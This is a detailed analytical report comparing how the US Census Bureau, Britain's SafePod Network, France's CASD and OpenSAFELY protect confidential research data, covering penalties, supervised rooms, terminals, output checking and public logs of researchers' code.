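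If a researcher discloses confidential information, the Bureau suspends her status immediately. Its deputy director then decides what to do, consulting the Internal Revenue Service if tax data are involved, and may impose a lifetime ban or refer the case for prosecution. The Bureau also tells the head of her institution.

Her breaches can also affect her colleagues, as they can under the Danish and ONS schemes. The Bureau can close a centre, temporarily or permanently, after two or more confirmed breaches there within twelve months. Pressure from colleagues to follow the rules probably works better in the centre, where they can see her, than when she is at home.

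The National Center for Health Statistics has similar sanctions. Under its *Data Use Agreement* (2023), researchers who knowingly break the conditions may lose their access, and the director may bar them from using the data again. Russell told FedScoop that the consequences for photographing results before review include ending the person's access and informing their employer, but he did not mention prosecution.

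He also said that he had seen journal articles based on restricted data, and that his centre could not explain how the data had left the system. "We know it happens," he said. Outside researchers had not yet begun using the enclave, so home or office access through it cannot have been the cause. The remark is therefore some evidence that data also leaked under the older arrangements, including the rooms. It also shows the limits of detection, since the centre could not trace how the data got out even though the articles named their authors.

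### How far penalties can replace supervision

Supporters of home access can argue that accredited researchers are unusually easy to deter. The service knows who they are, where they live and who employs them. Its logs record what they open, so if a figure leaks, the service can list the few people who had seen it. Most have spent years acquiring skills that are worth much less without access to data, and even a letter of complaint to the dean could do lasting harm to their careers.

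A calculating researcher will refrain from a breach if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance she sees of getting caught, *L* is what she would lose and *G* is what she would gain. As an invented example, suppose that losing her career would cost her $1 million and that she puts the chance of getting caught at one in a thousand. Her expected loss is $1,000, which may well be enough to stop her photographing a table to avoid a six-week review. But if someone offers her $50,000 for a competitor's sales figures, the penalty deters her only if she puts the chance of getting caught above 5 per cent.

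This suggests that penalties work well against shortcuts and less well against bribery. That is reassuring for most research data, because few people would pay much for a single survey response, but less so for the accounts of large companies. The difference in maximum prison sentences, two years in Britain and five in the United States, probably matters little. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and working from home mainly affects the likelihood, since a researcher at home may reasonably think that nobody would ever know.

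The argument also assumes that she makes a decision, but someone who leaves her screen unlocked while she answers the door hasn't made one. Penalties can still make her more careful, and according to the Bureau's brochure on tax data, they can apply under Title 13 even to mistaken disclosures. But it is doubtful that a glance over her shoulder would count as "communicating" the data.

Heavy penalties can make carelessness harder to discover. The Bureau wants researchers to report a suspected breach involving personal information within an hour, but a researcher who does so risks her own access and possibly her centre. The policy partly reduces this risk. If she reports an accidental disclosure herself, and the Bureau would have approved the information for release, it may decide not to write to her superiors. A promise of more leniency would probably bring in more reports, which are more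 important to services that rely on researchers' honesty than to those with someone in the room to watch them.

Compromised computers are a more serious problem, because the threat of prison does not deter an unknown intruder, who may well be in another country. It does give the researcher a reason to keep her computer clean, but at home she uses her own, without even the British safeguard of one that her employer maintains. Malicious software already on it could record the screen and send the pictures later, and a loyal researcher might never know.

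The Bureau requires researchers to keep living in the United States and never lets them work on their projects from abroad. They lose their status if they work overseas for three months or more. These rules keep current users within reach of American courts, but they can't bring back someone who has already left the country with what she remembers or photographed.

The law also only partly covers other people in the home. Section 214 applies only to people who have sworn the oath or hold certain official roles, so it does not cover a researcher's husband who reads the screen and repeats what he saw. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 covers more people, because its ban on disclosure applies to anyone who received personal information directly or indirectly from the statistics authority.

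## SafePods and SafePoints: small supervised rooms at universities

Besides allowing home working, Britain has tried to bring supervised rooms closer to researchers. A SafePod is a small prefabricated safe room, usually at a university, where accredited researchers can use data from several services. The University of St Andrews runs the SafePod Network and the ESRC funds it. Chris Dibben and Darren Lightfoot developed it at the Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research, according to SCADR's *SafePod Network*.

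### Booking and using a booth

Ritchie described SafePods as metal boxes about a third of the size of a shipping container. They are roughly 2.7 metres wide, 3.3 metres deep and 2.4 metres high (Lightfoot 2021, *SPN General Overview*). The researcher has a desk, monitors, a keyboard and a mouse, and a camera films her. The computer is in a separate locked compartment that she may not open. It is normally a thin client connected to the data service's servers, so the SafePod holds no data. If a service cannot offer a remote connection, it may install an encrypted computer or drive with the data on it.

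To book a booth, a researcher needs an approved project with one of the participating data services and must pass a questionnaire on the network's rules, which she can retake as often as she likes. Under the SafePod Network's *SPN User Policy and Agreement* (2022), she should request a session at least three days ahead. The data service then decides whether to allow it and on what conditions.

On the day, a coordinator at the host university checks her passport or driving licence and gives her a swipe card for the door. (Ritchie wrote that the locks were biometric, but the network's policy describes cards.) She leaves her laptop and other belongings in a locker on the outside of the booth. Inside, she closes the door, chooses her data service from a menu and logs in. From then on, even the coordinator may not enter. Opening the door switches the monitor off, so anyone who walks in sees a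 blank screen.

For each booking, the data service can ban phones, let the researcher keep hers in her pocket unused, or let her use it freely. It can also allow a second researcher, specific books, or notes on a whiteboard, which the researcher must wipe clean before leaving. Depending on the booking, the same booth can therefore be stricter or laxer than an American research data centre.

Hosts must offer bookings from ten to four on weekdays, and some offer only those hours. A researcher may leave her analysis running overnight only if the data service agrees and she has booked the booth for the following day.

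### Who watches, and who is responsible

The camera records everyone who enters the booth. A data service can make filming a condition of access and then watch live or request the recording (Milne and Lightfoot, 2022, *CCTV Governance Statement*). St Andrews also records every session to investigate suspected misuse or damage. The host university must ask St Andrews for footage and show a lawful reason to see it. The network normally deletes recordings after 30 days.

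Researchers may work without anyone watching, because each data service decides whether to have staff on duty during a session, and the coordinator is outside. The network planned to add software from September 2022 that would detect phones on camera and alert staff to review the footage. In November 2025, the SafePod Network's *Behaviour recognition software* still listed no booths with the software.

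The data service still approves researchers, provides their logins and checks their outputs. The host university owns the booth and must let researchers from other institutions use it. It also provides at least two coordinators, who have passed a background check, and keeps the power and local network running. A designated senior person oversees this. According to the SafePod Network, nobody can use the booth if that person goes on leave without a stand-in.

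St Andrews is responsible for designing the booths, the cameras and the computer system that links each booth to the data services. It arranges security tests and promises to have faults repaired within ten working days. It can also suspend a researcher while it investigates a suspected breach, ban her permanently from every SafePod, and tell her employer and the other data services. She could therefore lose access to several services after a breach involving one service's data, which is a heavier penalty than most of them could impose alone.

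### One accreditation for every booth

All SafePods have the same design and procedures, so a data service that accredits one has accredited them all. It would otherwise have to assess each university's room separately. The ONS, the UK Data Service and SAIL took part from the launch in September 2021. The Scottish Government, National Records of Scotland and the Northern Irish health service have since joined, according to ADR UK's *Our data services*. The Leeds Institute for Data Analytics has also joined. Researchers could previously use its data only in the institute's own safe rooms, according to ADR UK's *Leeds Institute for Data Analytics data now available through the SafePod Network* (2024).

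Even with shared accreditation, data owners can accept that SafePods are secure and still keep their data out of them. The UK Data Service offers its controlled datasets through SafePods only if the data owner has approved this.

Standardisation also means that a weakness in the booths' design or shared computer system could affect every site and several data services at once. The network has summaries of a physical security assessment and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but the SafePod Network's *Policies* indicates that neither summary is public. Researchers and the public therefore have to rely on the data services' judgement that the booths are secure.

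### Sites, costs and SafePoints

Researchers could book five SafePods at the launch and 15 by April 2022, according to the UK Data Service (2022). The network aimed to have 24 by the end of that year, but Ritchie counted only 21 in August 2024. The 24th and last went to St Andrews itself.

There seem to be no published figures for how many sessions researchers book or what a SafePod costs. Six months after the launch, ADR UK's *The SafePod Network* reported, without giving numbers, that bookings were rising every month. Ritchie found that booths could be fully booked weeks in advance.

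He also found that hosts struggled to fit the booths into their buildings. The SafePoint, launched in March 2025, uses an office the university already has, according to ADR UK's *Secure data access opportunity from the SafePod Network* (2025). The network approves the room and supplies a camera, a locked cupboard for the computer and a purpose-built desk surrounded by a high screen. The researcher wears a Bluetooth tag, and the monitors switch off when she moves away from the desk, according to the SafePod Network's *Booking Terms and Conditions*. One SafePoint model is for one or two people. The other is for up to four people working together, or for people on two separate projects with a partition between them.

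A university that agrees to admit outside researchers can apply for ESRC funding to cover half the price of the desk and all of its running costs. *SafePoint Information and Application Procedures* (Lightfoot, 2025) put the university's share at about £6,000 for the smaller desk and £9,000 for the larger one, which implies full prices of roughly £12,000 and £18,000. The university also pays for delivery, installation, VAT and any alterations to the room. It can instead buy a SafePoint outright and reserve it for its own researchers, but then it also pays the running costs.

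The first SafePoints opened in January 2026, with four desks in the library of the London School of Economics (ADR UK, 2026). They partly replace the London safe room that the ONS closed in 2022, at least for data whose owners accept SafePoints.

### Why researchers still book rooms

Ritchie expected home working to reduce demand for SafePods substantially, but by 2024 it did not seem to have done so. One reason was that some data owners still required researchers to use a safe room. At the ONS, researchers must do a whole project in a safe room if it uses even one such owner's dataset.

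The other reason was that many universities had never set up their own remote connection. Ritchie found this surprising, since the ONS agreement offered large benefits for relatively little commitment. The early application form had been needlessly complex for universities, but he thought most of the delay came from problems within the universities.

Some researchers use a SafePod because the data owner has good grounds for requiring a room, and the booth saves them a longer journey. Others use one only because their university hasn't signed the agreement, even though the data owner would let them work from their offices. Without figures on how bookings divide between the two groups, high demand for SafePods is weak evidence that the data should be accessed only in a supervised room.

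SafePoints could even prolong this problem. A university that has paid for one may feel less pressure to arrange remote access, although its researchers would gain more from working in their own offices. But a SafePoint may be the better purchase for a university whose researchers mostly need data whose owners won't allow access from offices or homes.

### Comparing a booth with a home

A booth removes several risks of working from home. The coordinator compares the researcher's face with her identity document, so a colleague can't use her login. The service knows where she is, and her family can't see the screen. She uses the network's computer, so malicious software on her own laptop can't record what she sees. She can't share her screen from a SafePod, which stops uninvited people from viewing it on a call but makes it harder to work with colleagues elsewhere.

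The protection against phone cameras is weaker. Even when a data service bans phones, the coordinator only asks the researcher what she is taking inside, and the network's rules do not mention a search. She could hide a phone in her clothes, although using it in front of the room's camera would be risky if someone might check the footage.

How much this deters her depends on how often the service checks the footage. If, for illustration, it reviewed one session in fifty and always noticed a phone, her chance of getting caught would be 2 per cent. That is probably enough to stop her photographing a table to save time, but it is below the 5 per cent needed to deter the researcher in the earlier bribery example. If the leak came to light after 30 days, the network would probably have deleted the recording. Leaks that surface in journal articles, like those that the National Center for Health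 Statistics could not trace, would often be discovered too late.

The booths also have little capacity. At the minimum opening hours, 24 booths provide a total of 720 hours a week. If all 868 projects that the ONS counted in July 2026 depended on SafePods, each would get about 50 minutes a week, assuming no one from another data service booked a session. Some hosts may open for longer, but the network could not replace home working for most researchers.

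Researchers who use a SafePod still have to travel, though less far. They told Ritchie that the sites were unevenly spread around the country and that demand for them made work hard to plan. They can't check a result in the evening or use a spare half hour between classes. Wheelchair users need a coordinator to open the door. The network also warns that some of its rooms get hot in summer.

There seems to be no published evidence that researchers in SafePods cause fewer breaches than researchers at home. Comparing reported incidents wouldn't settle the matter, because a SafePod's camera might reveal a phone that nobody would have noticed at home. SafePods could therefore have more reported breaches and still be safer. An anonymous survey asking researchers in both settings how often other people had seen their screens would be more useful.

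For now, the case for SafePods depends on the risks they plausibly remove. It is strongest for records that would be valuable to an outsider after a single glance. For most other data, the extra protection is probably too small to justify the lost working time, particularly if the researcher already has a private office.

### A portable version

The network is also developing the SafePack, a portable case for supervising researchers in their own offices and homes. It contains the network's computer, a camera, a system to protect the monitor and a location tracker. The researcher connects a keyboard, mouse, monitor and network cable to it, according to the SafePod Network's *Secure data access Services*.

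This would address two weaknesses of ordinary home working, since the service could see who was at the screen and would know where the case was. But no coordinator would check the researcher's identity or hold her phone, and the camera would miss anything out of view. If she used her own monitor, she might also be able to record the video signal from its cable. She may reasonably mind being filmed at home more than in a booth.

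The SafePack doesn't appear to have launched by early October 2026. The SafePod Network listed it among its services in March, but in May it was still showing a prototype and expected to launch it later in the year. In August, ADR UK's *SafePod Network* listed only SafePods and SafePoints. Data owners would also have to decide whether a home with a SafePack counts as a safe room. If they decide it doesn't, the SafePack won't help researchers whose data is restricted to safe rooms.

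## France's CASD terminal and the controls on a remote desktop

The SafePack's older French counterpart is the SD-Box, a terminal that the Secure Data Access Centre (CASD) designed in 2010 for use in researchers' own offices. CASD is a public body that the national statistics institute, INSEE, helped to start. The box holds no data and does little besides connect the researcher to a server on CASD's premises.

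CASD's staff first visited similar services elsewhere in Europe, according to CASD's *SD-Box*. They quickly rejected software that would run on the researcher's own computer because they thought it unsafe, intrusive and expensive to support. Other people would have maintained those computers, and CASD would have had to attach a fingerprint reader to each one. This reasoning dates from about 2010 and is partly about maintenance, so it isn't strong evidence against a well-managed laptop today. CASD also has a reason to favour its own terminal, since part of its job is to market the technology to companies.

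In 2024 CASD had 720 projects, 1,918 active user accounts, 543 data sources and 1,311 boxes, about a fifth of them outside France, according to its *Activity Report 2024* (2025). The number of boxes had doubled since 2020. In *Données sensibles pour la recherche scientifique* (December 2025), CASD's director, Kamel Gadouche, reported 655 data sources, 1,417 boxes and, as of May 2025, 1,956 active accounts. He put the growth in data sources at 9 per cent, but an increase from 543 to 655 is about 21 per cent, so the two totals probably use different definitions.

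The sources include tax returns, wages, hospital stays and criminal records from more than 40 data owners. Gadouche reported that 72 per cent of projects use data from more than one owner. Private companies have also used the service. Meta signed a contract with CASD in 2023 to give researchers access to Facebook data, and another in 2024 for up to seven projects on Instagram.

### From enrolment to login

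A researcher first needs permission to use the data, which for official statistics comes from a national committee on statistical confidentiality. CASD's *Guide utilisateur* (2026) then requires her to attend a three-hour session by video and take a ten-question quiz. Afterwards she has to go to CASD in person to give her fingerprints and collect a smart card, and go back for another if she loses it.

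The researcher's institution signs a contract to host the CASD terminal at a named site, in a secure, lockable room. This normally rules out working from home. She may connect only a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The terminal uses the university's internet connection but is otherwise independent of the university's computers. It stays on day and night and installs its own security updates.

To log in, she inserts her card, types a PIN, chooses a project and puts her finger on the reader. Security specialists distinguish between something a person has, something she knows and something she is, and CASD requires all three. Someone who stole the card and learned the PIN would still need her finger. CASD stores an encrypted description of her fingerprint on its servers, and the only key is on her card. According to CASD, its own staff therefore cannot read or reconstruct the print.

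Researchers used to need a separate card for each project and had to give their fingerprint more than once. CASD has since introduced a card that needs only one fingerprint check and can open several projects. But a check at login only confirms who started the session, so the researcher could still let a colleague take over. She has to remove the card whenever she leaves the room, even briefly. Her calculations continue on the server, and she can return to them later from any SD-Box.

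CASD describes the connection between the box and its servers as a secure web link. One of the box's error messages contains the term "sstp server", which suggests that the box uses the Secure Socket Tunneling Protocol. This protocol encrypts traffic in the same way as secure websites, so anyone listening on the university's network would see only encrypted data. CASD does not seem to have published which cipher it uses.

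The researcher then sees an ordinary desktop with statistical software. She can open the records and share a workspace with the other members of her project, but she cannot reach the internet, print, or copy anything off the desktop. Each project has its own virtual server.

### Files in and out

A researcher who wants to bring in a file normally sends it to CASD's staff with a description. CASD refuses executable programs, which could be malicious. It also refuses data she intends to match with the records unless her authorisation explicitly covers this, because a list of names and addresses might let her identify people whose names have been removed from the records.

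A researcher can import short texts, such as a piece of code, without going through the staff. She pastes up to 5,000 characters into a web page, and they appear on her project's server within two minutes. CASD limits how often she can do this. The limit matters because 5,000 characters can also hold about 500 French company numbers, which have nine digits each.

To take results out, a researcher puts them in a compressed folder, describes the contents and names the data sources used. CASD staff check the files against the data owners' confidentiality rules, then release them, remove some or refuse the request. They usually answer within one or two working days, though large or complex requests can take five or more. The US Census Bureau tells its researchers to allow at least six weeks.

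CASD limits this work by giving each project a default of 20 export credits for its full duration, each worth 30 minutes of staff time. Projects that run out have to order more. In 2024 staff checked about 5,700 outputs by hand. If each had taken one credit, the checks would have taken 2,850 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs, so checking every output before release looks manageable for a service of this size. CASD is also developing software, trained on its past decisions, that would flag risky files for a human expert.

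Some data owners allow a faster route, in which the system checks the size and frequency of requests and sends the files without anyone reading them first. The data owner can still inspect them later. Statistics Denmark's early system worked similarly. On these projects, the strict login and locked-down desktop do little to stop a careless researcher from sending out a disclosive table.

### What each control is meant to stop

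Most services let researchers connect from an ordinary computer rather than a dedicated terminal, but these services face the same threats. Each of the usual controls addresses a fairly narrow part of the problem.

| Control | Main threat | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | An outsider with a stolen or guessed password | A researcher who logs in and lets someone else use the session |
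| Managed device | Malicious software on a neglected personal computer | Malicious software that the employer also misses |
| Private network | Eavesdropping between the researcher and the service | Spying at either end of the connection |
| Approved addresses | Login attempts from the rest of the internet | An attacker who is already inside an approved network |
| No clipboard, printing or internet | Copying records out of the secure environment | Copying by hand or with a camera |
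| Separate project spaces | Using or linking records without permission | A researcher who remembers what she saw in another project |
| Output checking | Results that reveal a person or firm | Mistakes by the checker, or information that someone has hidden on purpose |

Having an employer manage the researcher's computer matters most on an ordinary remote desktop, because that computer displays everything she sees. The employer can install updates promptly, restrict what she installs and look for signs of an intrusion, but the computer is still a general-purpose machine that also opens e-mail and web pages. The SD-Box opens neither, so it avoids these routes of infection. But CASD has to supply and maintain well over a thousand boxes, and they share the SafePods' weakness of all having the same design.

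The blocks on copying are aimed partly at people who mean no harm. Arenas and colleagues used the term "workaround breach" for cases where a well-intentioned researcher finds the secure system slow and copies the dataset to her own laptop to get on with her work. A barrier that can be got around would not deter a spy, but they argued that it may be enough to discourage her, particularly if she also understands why it is there.

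Blocking internet access from inside the environment also means that malicious code brought in with an imported file has no direct way to send the records to its author. Output checking is a further obstacle, though a checker looking for small cell counts might miss data that someone had hidden in a graph or a program.

CASD's separate project spaces help protect the identities of companies in data from the Banque de France, the French central bank. The bank's rules require CASD to encrypt the company numbers in any project that uses its records. If a team already has other business data with the real numbers, CASD copies the team's workspace, adds the bank's records to the copy and encrypts every company number there. The two workspaces can exist side by side for up to a year, but they do not communicate. Staff remove all company numbers from any documents before moving them between the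 two. Otherwise, the team could use the real numbers to identify companies in the bank's files.

### Where the researcher appears to be

University researchers usually connect to a British trusted research environment in one of two ways, both generally through a VPN. The choice affects what the service can find out about their location. Ritchie's review describes the difference.

Suppose a researcher at the University of Leeds is staying in a hotel in Spain. In the first arrangement, she connects to a host computer in Leeds, which connects to the data service. The service sends its replies to the host's numerical internet address, so it sees an address in Leeds, as it would if she were at her desk. The university's logs probably show the address she used in Spain, but the service would have to ask for them.

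With this arrangement, the university's host keeps the same address, so the service only has to approve that address once and can refuse connections from all others. This blocks anyone who has stolen a password but has no access to the university's systems. It cannot enforce a rule that researchers work only from home or only in Britain.

In the second arrangement, her laptop connects directly to the service, and its internet address now indicates that she seems to be in Spain. The service could refuse the connection, although she might disguise her address by connecting through another computer in Britain. The list of approved addresses becomes much harder to maintain, because each researcher has a different address and home internet providers often change them. Ritchie found that services did not use such lists when researchers connected directly from home.

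The first arrangement is therefore better at keeping out strangers but worse than the second at locating researchers. A service could combine them by requiring the university to pass on the researcher's original address, but it would then depend on the university to report it correctly. Ritchie noted that these connections involve many choices that organisations may never have made explicitly. Some let researchers reach the host from home over an unencrypted connection, so only the second half of the route is protected.

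CASD has less of a problem because its boxes are supposed to stay in one place. The host institution registers the box's public IP address or range of addresses, and a box without a registered address cannot connect. This shows that the box is on the institution's network, but not whether it is in the locked office named in the contract or in an open-plan room down the corridor.

### Five tiers of sensitivity

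CASD gives nearly all its users the same terminal, whether they study farm surveys or criminal records. A service could instead vary the controls with the data. The 2019 design by Arenas and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, has five tiers, each with its own rules for moving data and software, admitting users and managing their devices:

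- Tier 0 is for information that is already public or ready to publish.
- Tier 1 is for information that researchers keep private only to stay ahead of their competitors.
- Tier 2 is for records that have reliably lost their link to individuals, and for business information whose disclosure would do little harm.
- Tier 3 is for most personal data, and for information that is commercially or politically sensitive.
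- Tier 4 is for data whose disclosure could seriously endanger people, or that foreign states or organised criminals are likely to want.

The tiers differ mainly in the threats they are designed to address. At Tier 2, the main dangers are people working around the controls and mistakenly believing that a dataset is anonymous. At Tier 3, the service also has to expect break-ins by competent hackers, campaigners, journalists and ordinary criminals. At Tier 4, it has to consider that an attacker may join the research team.

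The design requires a secured room because of this last possibility. Two-factor login and a managed laptop do not help much against an infiltrator, because she has a valid account and a proper computer. Most records in ordinary social research would probably fall in Tier 3 or below, so the design gives little support to a general rule that confidential data belongs in a secured room.

The people responsible classify a dataset together with the other data in the project and the planned analysis, so its tier can differ between projects. Public social media posts might belong in Tier 0 on their own, for example, but a project that used them to work out who had an undiagnosed neurological condition would need a higher tier from the start, because it would produce much more sensitive information.

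The lead researcher and the data owner's representative each assess the work, and an independent referee joins them if it is likely to be Tier 2 or above. If they can't agree, they should seriously reconsider the project, and if it goes ahead, the highest tier that anyone proposed applies. This rule is cautious, but it lets the most cautious assessor impose needlessly strict controls. Arenas and colleagues, who proposed the rule, also warned that such controls are dangerous because researchers are more likely to work around them or avoid the secure system altogether.

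CASD's uniform approach has the same weakness, but it is simpler. Many CASD projects combine sources, so a tiered system would often put them in a high tier anyway.

### The screen itself

None of these controls stops a researcher from photographing her screen, and the box has no way to detect a phone. CASD's terms of use forbid such photographs, even of login pages and error messages, unless CASD has made a written request for one. The rule is easy to understand and prevents disputes about whether a particular image contained data.

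The researcher also supplies her own monitor. She could probably put a recording device on the cable between it and the box, which would capture everything she displayed in better quality than a phone would. This would break the ban on capturing the image and the rule that she may connect only a screen, keyboard and mouse, but the box might not detect the device. CASD also requires her to place the screen so that only she can see it, and relies on her to do so.

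CASD has started to check some of this in person. Its *Visits to SD-Box hosting sites* announced visits to certain institutions to check where the boxes are, which way the screens face and whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. A visit could well find a box in the wrong room or a screen facing a corridor, but, like the Census Bureau's video inspections, it is much weaker evidence of how researchers behave on other days.

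Technical audits also provide little evidence about what researchers do in front of the screen. According to CASD, a July 2024 audit by the security company Orange Cyberdefense confirmed that its system was very secure, which is reassuring about the servers, the network and perhaps the box.

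## OpenSAFELY and the logging of researchers' work

OpenSAFELY, a remote job system for English health records, never shows researchers anyone's records, so a photograph of the screen does less harm. Researchers write code against made-up data, the code runs on real records inside the companies that already store them, and only checked tables and graphs come out. The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine developed it in 2020 to study COVID-19. In 2024 Ritchie counted it as the only remote job system in Britain.

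The companies TPP and EMIS supply GPs with record systems that together cover more than 99 per cent of England's population (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, *OpenSAFELY*, 2024). Before any research use, the companies replace patients' identities with codes and leave out doctors' free-text notes. NHS England runs the service and approves the projects. It had approved 200 projects on COVID-19 by December 2025, according to a leaflet for patients (Practice365, *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, 2025). The service is now opening to other health research under a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it (NHS England, *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions*).

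### One study from code to table

In January 2024 the NHS launched Pharmacy First, which lets pharmacists treat seven common conditions, such as sore throats and urinary infections, without a GP. Researchers wanted to know who used it and how well GPs' records captured the consultations.

Researchers define the patients and variables they need in ehrQL, a query language written for OpenSAFELY. The software can generate dummy data with the same columns as the real dataset but no real patients, so researchers can test a full analysis and correct most coding errors before the code runs on real records. They then put the code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and request a run through OpenSAFELY's jobs site.

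Anyone can look up the runs. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for number 24920 shows that Viveck Kingsley, who co-led the study, requested seven actions, which took two hours and 43 minutes. The first extracted a dataset of patients. The page labels this file "highly sensitive", so researchers can never open it and can only send code to run on it. A second script turned the file into a summary table labelled "moderately sensitive", which an approved researcher can view after logging in to the secure environment. The page also gives the exact version of the code.

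OpenSAFELY researchers still use a remote desktop to look at their results, but it does not show them the database or the dataset they extracted from it.

When the results are ready, the researcher explains each file and asks for its release. Two trained checkers review it independently and aim to reply within five working days, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*. A file may have at most 5,000 rows. In this study, the team removed every count of seven or fewer and rounded the rest to the nearest five, so no count below 10 could appear.

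The tables, from this run or a similar one, came out in October 2025. *OpenSAFELY Pharmacy First* (Kingsley, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) reported 340,710 patients with at least one recorded consultation, 67.3 per cent of them female. It also reported 55 uncomplicated urinary infections in male patients, although the service treats only women for this condition. A reader can work out that the true number was between 53 and 57, but not who the patients were.

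Rounding also protects against comparisons between releases. Suppose an unrounded table shows 111 patients with a condition and an updated one shows 112. Someone who knows that one person joined the practice between the two releases could guess that person's diagnosis. If the counts are rounded to the nearest five, both tables show 110.

### What a researcher can still see

Checkers see only the files that a researcher asks to take out. Inside the secure environment, she can look at all her results, which may include small counts. In principle, she could write a query that matches only her neighbour, add a diagnosis, and see whether the count was one or zero. She would then know whether her neighbour had that diagnosis, without having asked for any file to be released.

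Log files, which a computer produces automatically when code runs, are another weak point. A programmer looking for an error often prints the first ten rows of a table, and on real data those rows would describe patients. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* forbids such commands in code for real data and shows users only the last 10 kilobytes of each file. The policy describes the likely exposure as a few rows about arbitrary patients, with their identities replaced by codes. That is a reasonable description of an accident, but 10 kilobytes could hold about 100 rows of 100 characters each, and someone acting deliberately could run the code again to see more.

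The file labels also matter, because a researcher who labelled a patient-level file as moderately sensitive might be able to open it, unless an automatic check stopped her. In the Pharmacy First study, the labels are in a pipeline file that is part of the project's own code.

All these routes give much less access to the records than an ordinary remote desktop, where an accredited researcher can browse them for as long as she likes. They also require her to specify what she is looking for in program code, which the service keeps.

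OpenSAFELY has no more control over the researcher's room than a remote desktop service does. Its *Requesting release of research outputs* forbids researchers to describe unreleased results to anyone, copy them onto paper, share their screens or let someone look over their shoulders. This is stricter than at other British services, where Ritchie found that screen sharing was tacitly permitted, and probably just as hard to enforce. But an onlooker would usually see only a table of totals.

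### Code logs and session recordings

Desktop services keep records of researchers' work too. The Census Bureau logs activity at its terminals, and the SafePod Network films its booths. OpenSAFELY permanently records what code was run, who ran it, when, and which files left the system, and it makes most of this record public.

A log of commands is less informative on a desktop than in a remote job system. It can show that a researcher opened a table, but the command would be the same whether she was checking for errors or looking for her neighbour. A video of her screen would show which rows she displayed but not why, and someone would have to watch it. If 200 projects each used a desktop for ten hours a week, the service would collect 2,000 hours of video a week, and watching 2 per cent of it would take one employee 40 hours.

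Whether any such record improves security depends on its purpose, which might be to deter misuse by researchers, to catch a breach before it does harm, or to find out afterwards what happened.

A log deters misuse only if researchers believe that someone may read it. OpenSAFELY publishes the researcher's name beside each run and keeps the code permanently, so a search for her neighbour's records could embarrass her years later. A SafePod researcher has much less to fear from the camera once the network deletes the footage, normally after 30 days. But OpenSAFELY's public logs may go unread, and a researcher who has never heard of a colleague being questioned about her code may reasonably conclude that nobody checks them.

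OpenSAFELY's log is less useful for catching a breach in time. The system runs code automatically, so a researcher may see the results before anyone else has read it. According to Nab and colleagues, a team can keep its code private while it develops the analysis, but must publish it with the results and no later than 12 months after first running code on real data. Until then, outsiders can see that code was run but may not be able to read the analysis. Staff can audit the code sooner, although the log file policy doesn't set a schedule for this. If they find code that prints patient data, they discuss with the team how to prevent it and whether it counts as a breach.

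Output checking is the control that can stop a disclosive table before its release, because files stay inside the secure environment until checkers approve them. Statistics Denmark once checked files after release, which is too late to prevent disclosure.

The log is most useful for reconstructing what happened, which the National Center for Health Statistics could not do when restricted data appeared in journal articles. If a paper based on OpenSAFELY contained a suspicious figure, an investigator could find the released file, the code that produced it, the person who ran the code and the person who released the file. The investigator could then run the same code on dummy data to see what it did.

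Even with the log, running the code again on the real data may give slightly different numbers, because TPP rebuilds its database every week as patients move and doctors correct their records. In the Pharmacy First run, six of the seven actions specify a numbered version of their software, but one specifies only "latest", so an investigator would have to establish which version that was. The log would show how the researcher made an unreleased table, but not whether she photographed it.

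### Objections to public logs

Reviewing everything takes a lot of staff time. At OpenSAFELY, two people check each released file. *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), published by the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group that develops the system, reports that they still completed 91 per cent of reviews within seven days and 49 per cent within two. A project may need several reviews before a file is released. About 30 per cent of rejections are for unrounded counts, 25 per cent for poor explanations and 20 per cent for small counts that the researcher should have removed. Checkers therefore seem to spend much of their time catching careless mistakes rather than theft, and software could probably catch some of these mistakes first.

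Reading all the code would be a bigger task. In September 2025 OpenSAFELY's *Event log* listed a single request from a University of Bristol project with 896 jobs. Nobody is likely to read the code for all of them line by line, but because code is text, a program could search it for commands that print patients' rows. Although this search wouldn't catch a cleverly disguised query, it would cover far more of the work than an employee watching a small sample of video.

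Researchers may also object to being watched. OpenSAFELY's *Logs* for June 2026 show a named researcher starting one job just after nine in the evening and another before half past eight in the morning. Another researcher's run failed one morning with eight of its twelve jobs complete, and a longer one succeeded that afternoon. Her head of department or a rival could read this. A service could reduce the intrusion by publishing only the project and the date, and keeping the name and exact time for its own investigators. This would weaken the deterrent a little, because researchers would no longer be publicly accountable by name.

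In other respects the log is less intrusive than a camera. It covers only the times when code runs on patients' records, whereas a SafePod films the researcher for the whole session. An OpenSAFELY researcher can spend a week making mistakes on dummy data, and none of them will appear on the jobs site.

The third worry is that competitors will see unfinished work. Another team may be able to infer what is coming from a project's title and the timing of its runs, even while the code is private. The 12-month limit could also force a slow team to publish its methods before its findings. Nab and colleagues see a scientific benefit in the exposure, because a public record discourages researchers from testing many hypotheses and reporting only the ones that worked. This is a good reason to publish the code eventually, but not necessarily to keep the log live. A delay of a few months would protect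 unfinished work, though it would somewhat reduce public scrutiny.

The openness seems to have helped OpenSAFELY get access to the data. In a statement quoted by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the doctors' GP committee described its transparency as "a key factor in gaining our support". GPs' support matters because they remain responsible for their patients' records. By January 2026 more than 80 per cent of practices had agreed to activate the wider service, according to the oversight board's notes from OpenSAFELY (2026). Sceptical GPs would have less reason to agree if the log were private, even though it might be equally useful to an investigator.

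### The cost in flexibility

A researcher on a remote desktop can look at the data when a result seems wrong. She might notice at once that hundreds of patients have a diagnosis dated 1 January 1900, a date someone used for missing entries. On OpenSAFELY she has to suspect the problem first, then write and run code to count the dates. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of direct contact with the data can make problem-solving harder and slower.

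Dummy data help with only some of this. The software creates them without using the real records, so they have the right columns but unrealistic relationships between those columns. A researcher can use them to test whether her regression runs, but not to check whether its result is plausible or whether enough patients have a rare disease to make a study worthwhile. She also shares the servers with other users, so a job may have to wait, according to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* guide.

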